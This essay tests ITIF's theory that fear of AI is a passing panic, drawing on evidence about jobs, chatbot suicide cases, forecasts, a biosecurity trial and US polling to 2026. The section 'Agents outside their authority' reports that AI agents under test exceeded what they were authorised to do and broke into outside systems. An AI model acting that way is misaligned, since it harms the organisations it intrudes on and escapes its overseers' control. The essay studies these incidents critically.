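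AI could solve olympiad mathematics problems before it could make a sandwich. This would have surprised Atkinson but not Hans Moravec, a roboticist who observed in 1988 that computers can match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Making a sandwich is therefore a poor test of danger, because writing software or persuading people doesn't require hands.

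### Did chatbots only parrot?

In their May 2023 report, Grady and Castro disputed Senator Chris Murphy's claim that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" and had "decided" to do so. They wrote that language models "parrot data they have been exposed to". ChatGPT, they said, cannot choose to teach itself anything and "did not learn the rules of chemistry", but only repeated what people had written about the subject.

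Grady and Castro were right that the model did not choose its training, since OpenAI had trained it on an enormous amount of text. But they also claimed that it had learned nothing, which doesn't follow. A student who reads chemistry textbooks because a teacher assigned them has still learned some chemistry.

There was already evidence against the parrot theory when they wrote. In a study first released in 2022, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers found they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that internal record of the board, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered position. So the model was tracking the game, not just repeating strings of moves it had seen. The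 study shows that training a program to predict text can give it more than memorized phrases, though a toy model of Othello doesn't prove that ChatGPT understood molecules.

In 2025 a team published ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, and compared leading models with human chemists on part of it. On average, the best models outscored the best chemists in the study. They also failed at some basic tasks and were often confident when wrong, so they shouldn't run a laboratory unsupervised. These results fit patchy knowledge of chemistry better than they fit parroting.

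Grady and Castro had supplied a counterexample themselves. The linguist Noam Chomsky had said that chatbots would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to others. They answered that ChatGPT recognised both readings, although the reply they printed explains only the shorter phrase "John is too stubborn", so the test was weaker than they thought. Using ChatGPT's grasp of an ambiguous sentence against Chomsky seems inconsistent with denying, a paragraph later, that it had grasped anything.

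### Jobs

ITIF's forecasts about employment have held up much better. Atkinson predicted in 2016 that AI would boost productivity modestly and have "no effect on the overall number of jobs or unemployment rates". A decade later, Stanford HAI found no sign of large-scale job losses in overall employment data. It cited a study of 12,000 European firms in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent without reducing employment in the short run.

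American productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade. Some economists think AI already contributed to that growth. Others don't, and Stanford HAI lists one estimate that AI currently adds 0.01 percentage points. Both views are consistent with Atkinson's word "modestly".

People who predicted mass unemployment have repeatedly been wrong. In his Senate briefing, Atkinson quoted President Coolidge's labour secretary, who wondered in the 1920s whether automatic machinery would leave "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment", and President Kennedy, who worried about automation in 1962. In the early 1980s the AI scientist Nils Nilsson wanted political leaders to "give up the notion of full employment". Hinton made a narrower mistake in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning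 would do the job better within five years. Radiologists now use AI to read scans, but they are still in short supply.

Atkinson also quoted Khosla among those with "even more dystopian" views, but Khosla is enthusiastic about AI and expects it to bring abundance. He also forecast what machines will be able to do, not how many people will be out of work. Grady and Castro pointed out a similar mistake in the press. *Vice* had reported that AI would affect 80 percent of American workers' jobs, but according to the OpenAI research behind the headline, about 80 percent of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

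The evidence that challenges ITIF's position concerns young workers. Stanford HAI reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20 percent since 2024, while employment of older developers has kept growing. One study of payroll data found that employment of early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen about 15 percent. Another study, of 285,000 American firms, traced the decline in junior jobs to slower hiring, which is harder to see than layoffs because nobody loses an existing job.

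AI may not be the whole cause. A third study found that the market for AI-exposed jobs began to weaken in early 2022, while technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic boom and months before ChatGPT appeared. A fall in employment confined to one age group in a few occupations is also compatible with a steady national total, which is all Atkinson had predicted.

Still, his forecast has passed only an easy test so far. Companies were using AI agents at single-digit rates in nearly all business functions in 2025, so most of the work that agents might take over was still being done without them. In one survey, a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In another, 6,000 executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over three years, a change that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. If AI does to most office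 work what it may be doing to junior programming, Atkinson will have to rely on his second argument, that people spend the savings on things other workers provide. That argument has held for two centuries, but nobody has tested it with a machine that can also do many of the new jobs.

### The chatbot and the novel

In 2023 *The Brussels Times* reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Grady and Castro accused the newspaper of "dangerously implying a causal link" and of repeating the claims of the 19th-century panic over novels. They had a good example from 1897, when an American newspaper blamed "sentimental novels" for the suicide of a 16-year-old girl whose father had forbidden her the attention of young men.

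Their caution about causes was sensible. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a reporter who knows only that a man talked to a chatbot before he died doesn't know what would have happened otherwise. But the comparison with novels overlooks that a chatbot responds to the particular person writing to it, so it can discourage him from seeking help or agree with his despair. It also leaves a record of the conversation, which gives a court much better evidence than the 1897 newspaper had.

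In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. In August 2025, parents in California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, which OpenAI has denied causing. According to Stanford HAI, American lawmakers and regulators stepped up their scrutiny of AI companions in August 2025. California passed a law on companion chatbots that October.

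Companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial they might win, so a settlement isn't an admission of fault. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its users in a given week, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them may have been in distress before they opened the program, so the figure can't by itself establish that chatbots caused it. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tested three leading chatbots that year and found that they generally declined to answer the riskiest questions about suicide but were inconsistent with those of intermediate risk. A trial at Dartmouth College found that a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms of depression compared with being on a waiting list.

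It remains uncertain how often chatbots contribute to suicides, and they may prevent some. But the evidence rules out treating the question as a repeat of an old panic, because the families complained about specific conversations and companies changed their products in response. Regulators who followed Grady and Castro's comparison would have had no reason to look into those complaints.

The same report was more accurate when it listed new cybersecurity threats and disputes over intellectual property among the risks it called "actual rather than imagined." In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books.

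### The warners' missed dates

ITIF's Center says that Yudkowsky predicted the Singularity by 2021, and it defines the Singularity as "the end of humanity" through superhuman machines. Yudkowsky did give that date, and he was wrong, but the definition is misleading. He made the prediction in a 1996 essay, when he was a teenager who looked forward to the Singularity, and he later disowned the essay. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper the Center cites as its source, mentions that Yudkowsky no longer endorsed the estimate.

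A better example for ITIF's purposes comes from 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. This dated forecast of extinction failed. His judgment may have improved since then, but his earlier confidence is a reason for caution when he speaks confidently about AI.

Musk has a worse record on dates because he gives them so often. In November 2014 he wrote in an online comment, which soon disappeared, that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous" happening within five years, or ten at most. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. He could defend the first forecast by arguing that "seriously dangerous" is vague, but he was comparing AI to demons at the time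 and is unlikely to have meant minor harms. The 2020 and 2024 forecasts were too early.

Musk's behaviour also fits badly with his warnings. Grady and Castro wrote that he created an AI company within a month after the pause letter, and they suspected that he had signed it to slow down his competitors. The actual dates slightly strengthen that suspicion. Nevada's records show that he registered the company, X.AI, on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, although the public learned of it only in April.

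This is a good reason to give Musk's signature very little weight. It doesn't apply to the signatories who had no company to protect, and it may even illustrate what they feared. Warnings alone won't slow the race if someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic builds it anyway to keep others from getting there first.

The letter is difficult to score as a forecast because its most frightening lines are questions, such as "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" It also set no date for a disaster, so the signatories weren't refuted when their proposed six months passed without one. They did assert that nobody could reliably control the systems that laboratories were racing to build, and the events of 2026 partly support this claim.

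Warnings about elections were more clearly wrong. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI fakes and the number of elections due. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters did receive calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote, and regulators fined the consultant responsible $6 million. But Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton sceptics, examined 78 known uses of AI in elections that year and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the major elections.

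Grady and Castro had called fears of AI misinformation "overblown", and for 2024 they were right. But these counts are incomplete, because fact-checkers can find a fake video that circulates in public but not a private conversation in which a chatbot changes someone's mind. Yuval Noah Harari, a historian, and Tristan Harris wrote in 2023 that by 2028 the US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". This is their one forecast still outstanding, and the word "might" will make it hard to disprove even in 2028.

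### Biology in the laboratory

Amodei's warning to the Senate in July 2023 was more careful than most. He said that AI could already supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack, and that extrapolating two to three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that it would supply the rest. Critics replied that laboratory work is much harder than reading instructions.

Active Site, a research group, tested this in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in early 2026. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. About half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference too small to be meaningful.

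The trial is good evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn any amateur into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence that AI gave no help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range from 0.74 times (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 times (a large help). Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a huge effect on the final result.

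The trial also didn't cover the models of late 2026, or people who already have some training and need help with one difficult step. The three-year period in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026 without a known attack of this kind. But he had forecast a capability, not an attack, and the trial measured that capability only at the two-year mark.

### Agents outside their authority

Some evidence also bears on Atkinson's assurance that nobody would build a human-level machine unless it was largely safe. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded what their developers had authorised and broke into outside organisations' systems. People stopped them, though in some cases the developers found out only afterwards.

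This weakens Atkinson's reason for confidence, though it doesn't refute him, because he was talking about machines with human-level intelligence and would deny that these agents had it. He thought developers would establish that a machine was safe before building it. Two of the most safety-conscious AI companies built agents and put them in conditions they wrongly believed were secure. If they can misjudge a system that people can still stop, his argument gives us little reason to think they will judge a more capable one correctly.

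The incidents support Russell's point at ITIF's 2015 debate that a machine can cause trouble without malice or consciousness. The agents appear to have been trying to complete the tests they were given, by means nobody had approved, and nothing suggests that they acted out of malice.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Nobody died, the agents didn't prevent people from shutting them down for good, and breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing eight billion people. To cause extinction, a system would have to become much more capable, keep pursuing something harmful, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The incidents make it a little easier to believe that a system would keep pursuing something harmful, but they are almost no evidence about whether it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

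### Why the absence of catastrophe settles so little

No AI system has killed large numbers of people or permanently escaped human control, and anyone who predicted that one would have by now was wrong.

How much this should reassure us depends on what the people giving the warnings predicted. If someone had said in 2014 that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe each year from 2015, their forecast gave about a 31 percent chance (0.9¹¹) of avoiding one through the end of 2025. Someone who saw no danger would have put that chance at 100 percent. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the second view by about three to one, and the ratio grows with each year that passes without one.

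Bostrom and Russell had warned about superintelligence, which nobody has built. They and ITIF were equally confident that no catastrophe of this kind would happen before it arrived, so the past eleven years without one are not evidence for either side. The evidence about how soon such machines might come has changed, and on that question Musk expected too much too early, while Atkinson expected far too little.

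## Has fear of AI risen and faded as the theory predicts?

In May 2023, Grady and Castro judged that the panic over generative AI was rising but had not peaked. ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023), the press release for their report, called this the "most volatile stage". Grady and Castro expected fear to decline once people became familiar with the technology and its benefits. Since then, about half of American adults have started using chatbots, and pollsters have asked every year how people feel about AI.

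### The polls since 2021

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. According to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the latest round surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The polling company Gallup and Bentley University run a similar yearly survey, which asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the results. The first two columns of figures below are Pew's and the last two are Gallup's.

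| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults | More concerned than excited, under 30 | More harm than good, all adults | More harm than good, under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | – | 40% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | – | 27% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 31% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 39% | 47% |

(Pew's figures for people under 30 in 2024 and 2025 come from Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026) and from Tynes, in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI* (2026).)

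Grady and Castro were right that fear was rising. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after ChatGPT's release. Pew had described AI differently in 2021, but it used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so a change in wording doesn't explain the rise.

The expected decline hasn't come. Two polls of this size can easily differ by two points by chance, so Pew's figures for concern about AI have been effectively flat since 2023. The share of people who are more excited than concerned was 18 percent in 2021, but it has also been flat since 2023, at around 10 percent.

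In the summer of 2025 there was decent evidence that the panic over AI had ended, as ITIF's theory predicts, but Gallup's figures have since moved back. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, then regained nearly all of that by 2026. Politicians had also seemed calmer. In March 2025 the Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of academics who are wary of AI regulation, wrote that California had stepped back from "the more panicky approaches to AI regulation that held sway in 2023".

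In March, 55 percent of people polled by Quinnipiac University (2026) expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points more than in April 2025. Pessimism rose even though the share who told Quinnipiac that AI currently affected their daily lives a lot stayed at 21 percent.

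The wording of such questions affects the answers a good deal. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data, and pointed out that many people choose a middle answer if offered one. In all five surveys, though, more people were negative about AI than positive.

Americans are also unusually worried. Pew asked its question in 25 countries in spring 2025, and 34 percent of people in the median country were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. A single round can't show whether fear is rising or falling in those countries, so the test here applies only to the United States.

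### Are people who use AI less afraid?

Many Americans have now used AI chatbots, and ITIF thinks such experience will calm their fears. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, found that 49 percent used chatbots, about half of them daily. About a third used them in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026), although the question has changed slightly since then. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent in a year.

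Americans also see AI's merits. Three in ten adults told Gottfried and colleagues that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5 percent said chatbots hurt it. In Gallup's survey, fewer people than in 2023 thought AI was worse than a human at driving a car or giving medical advice. So Americans have become more impressed by AI over those three years without becoming less worried about it.

The obvious next step is to compare users with non-users. Gottfried and colleagues break down opinions about AI's future by age, income, race, party and how much people have heard about AI, but not by chatbot use. We can still compare groups that use chatbots a lot with groups that don't:

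| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 48% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 38% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 35% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% |
| Asian adults | 70% | 24% |
| Republicans | 49% | 37% |
| Democrats | 50% | 43% |

Differences by income and race give ITIF some support. Wealthier people use chatbots more and fear AI less, and Asian Americans, the heaviest users in the table, are the least negative group. Gottfried and colleagues say that Asian adults still stand out after controlling for gender, age, income and education. But a wealthy person may be calm about AI because she owns shares in the companies that make it, so we can't conclude that using chatbots reduces fear.

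Differences by age are evidence against the idea that familiarity reduces fear of AI. The youngest adults use chatbots most and are the most negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years of the series, while among people under 30 it is still rising. Jobs are probably a large part of the reason, since 73 percent of people under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent in 2024. Familiarity doesn't reassure a student who learns, by using ChatGPT every day, that it can do the work of a junior employee.

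People who have heard a lot about AI are hardly less negative about it than people who have heard a little. In both groups, 31 percent expected AI to affect them personally in a negative way. Those who had heard a lot were more often positive (29 percent against 17 percent) and less often unsure. People who know more about AI seem more likely to be hopeful instead of undecided, but about as likely to be fearful.

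The best evidence on the mechanism comes from the two political parties. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these shares for people who are more concerned than excited:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

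Concern about AI among Republicans followed ITIF's curve, rising sharply, peaking in 2023 and then declining steadily. Among Democrats it rose in the same way and kept rising. Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at the same rate, so use is unlikely to explain the difference, but politics probably can. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 percent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely moved. President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In ITIF's account, politicians make a panic worse by repeating the fears, which leaves out the possibility that a president might calm them among his own party's voters.

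Fear affects who becomes a user, so even if a clean comparison found users calmer than non-users, the reason might only be that nervous people had stayed away. Non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that their main reason was lack of interest, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy, and about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year.

### Counting newspaper articles

Nobody seems to have published a count of articles about the dangers of AI like the one Castro made for RFID tags. Such a count would surely be high for 2026 but hard to interpret, because reporters had real incidents to cover that summer. An article about an AI agent breaking into a company's computers would add to the count whether or not anyone exaggerated.

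Grady and Castro themselves say that coverage of technology in general has become more negative over the last few decades. A researcher would therefore have to compare coverage of AI with coverage of other technologies before calling its tone a panic. The long-term trend also doesn't look much like the rise and fall the theory predicts.

### Warnings from inside the companies

ITIF attributes the alarm to resentful elites, threatened industries, professional critics and journalists. The only insiders among them are former executives who have turned on their old employers.

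The people who warned about AI in the summer of 2026 still worked at AI companies. In July, more than 1,200 laboratory employees asked for the means to slow AI development in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

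One reading is that insiders deserve the most attention because they have the best evidence. They work with models the public hasn't seen and read the records when something goes wrong. Many own shares in their employers, so a slowdown would cost them money. They differ from the monks and musicians in ITIF's histories, who feared other people's machines.

The other reading is that the warnings serve companies' commercial interests. When a company calls its product dangerously powerful, customers may mainly hear that it is powerful. Andreessen's point that rules can protect established companies also applies, since Anthropic can afford a team of resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. An industry-wide slowdown would also keep the current leaders ahead.

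The commercial reading fits Amodei better than it fits the employees. The step Anthropic took alone is the least demanding of the three, and the steps that might seriously slow its growth depend on rivals and governments agreeing. So the essay doesn't show that he would give up much for his beliefs, though he can believe every word and still profit from it. The pauses in training after the summer's incidents are somewhat better evidence that the companies are worried, because they lost time while competitors carried on. It is harder to see 1,200 individual employees as a marketing campaign, especially as they were asking for the power to slow down their own work.

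A better reason to discount the employees' letter is that some people joined these laboratories because they already thought AI was dangerous, and would probably have signed something like it whatever they saw at work. A signature from someone who used to dismiss the danger would be stronger evidence. Still, the letter and the essay count against ITIF's description of who spreads fear. Grady and Castro expected alarmists to lose their audience as a technology became popular, and to move on to something newer. Instead, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that leaders of the companies building the most capable models were calling for a slowdown.

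These warnings can't explain why the public hadn't calmed down by the first half of 2026. Quinnipiac's poll dates from March and Pew's from June, before the letter, the essay and the news of the incidents. Later polls asked different questions, so they don't show how much opinion changed over the summer. In the October poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. About two-thirds had told Gottfried and colleagues the same in February, when they could also answer "not sure".

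### Has the peak merely come later?

Grady and Castro wrote that generative AI was "not yet at the height of hysteria", so a later peak wouldn't contradict them. Three years is also short compared with their historical cases. Their chapter on film is the most useful comparison because it includes attendance figures. By 1910 about 26 million Americans, more than a quarter of the population, went to the cinema every week, but Grady and Castro place the Height of Hysteria in the 1920s. About a quarter of American adults now use chatbots daily, so on the same timetable fear of AI would not fall much before the late 2030s.

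This makes the timing fit but weakens the explanation that familiarity ends panics. If fear of films kept growing for over a decade while millions of people watched them every week, then watching films didn't calm people, or did so extremely slowly. ITIF has elsewhere assumed a much faster effect, and in 2016 it allowed only "a few years" for familiarity to calm fears about smart thermostats and similar devices. Grady and Castro also stressed how fast people were becoming familiar with generative AI, and cited an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. If familiarity ends panics, the one over generative AI should have been unusually short.

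The long timetable also makes ITIF's advice to legislators hard to accept. In 1932, some 36 years after films first reached London, Herbert Samuel told Parliament that the cinema did more good than harm. If generative AI took as long to gain acceptance, counting from the release of ChatGPT, governments following ITIF's advice would hold off on laws aimed at it until about 2058.

A cleverer defence is that "AI" isn't a single technology. In 2023 people associated the word with chatbots that wrote essays, and by 2026 it also covered agents that act on their own. People's worry may have shifted from the essays to the agents, in which case the flat trend in Pew's surveys would combine several overlapping cycles of fear. This could well be true, and pollsters could check it by asking about particular products. But if every new generation of AI starts another cycle, the public won't reach the theory's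 final stage until AI stops improving.

ITIF could also say that the polls measure dislike rather than panic. This argument has some merit. A person can be "more concerned than excited" about AI the way she is concerned about traffic. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what first came to mind when people thought of AI, only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, and about three in ten mentioned chatbots. In the October ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos survey covered by The Pulse of NH, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said it was good for them personally. ITIF might argue that people judge AI's effect on themselves from experience and its effect on society from the news, and that experience will eventually outweigh the news.

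Perhaps it will, but someone who finds a chatbot handy may also be right that other people will lose their jobs to it. Some of the answers go well beyond dislike. In the same survey, 33 percent saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, about as many as saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. ITIF itself treated much milder poll answers, about supermarket loyalty cards, as a sign that a panic had passed, so polls can also be used to show that one hasn't.

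### What would count against the theory

As Grady and Castro state the theory, hardly any trend in public fear would contradict it. They give no date for any stage, no level of fear that marks the peak and no way of measuring fear. If fear rises, the technology is in Rising Panic, and if it falls, in Deflating Fears. If it falls and then rises again, as in Gallup's survey, they can call the second rise a "micropanic", even though this one brought fear back to within a point of its 2023 level. If fear stays high for twenty years, the public hasn't reached the next stage. Because the theory fits all of these outcomes, it can't help a legislator predict which one is coming.

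The theory could easily be made testable. In Pew's survey, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in 2023. If familiarity calms people, at least half of that rise should have disappeared by, say, summer 2029, bringing the share down to 45 percent or lower. ChatGPT will be six and a half years old by then, and most adults will probably be using something like it. If more than two-thirds of adults are using chatbots by that date and the share is still above 45 percent, ITIF should accept that its theory has failed for AI. The exact date and threshold are open to argument, but ITIF would have to choose them before the results came in.

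Researchers can test the mechanism before 2029. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it can question the same people again. It could identify people who didn't use chatbots one year and compare how much concern changed by the next year among those who had started and those who hadn't. If ITIF is right, concern should have fallen more among those who started. People who start using a chatbot may already be warming to AI, which would bias the comparison in ITIF's favour, so finding no larger fall among them would be especially strong evidence against the mechanism.
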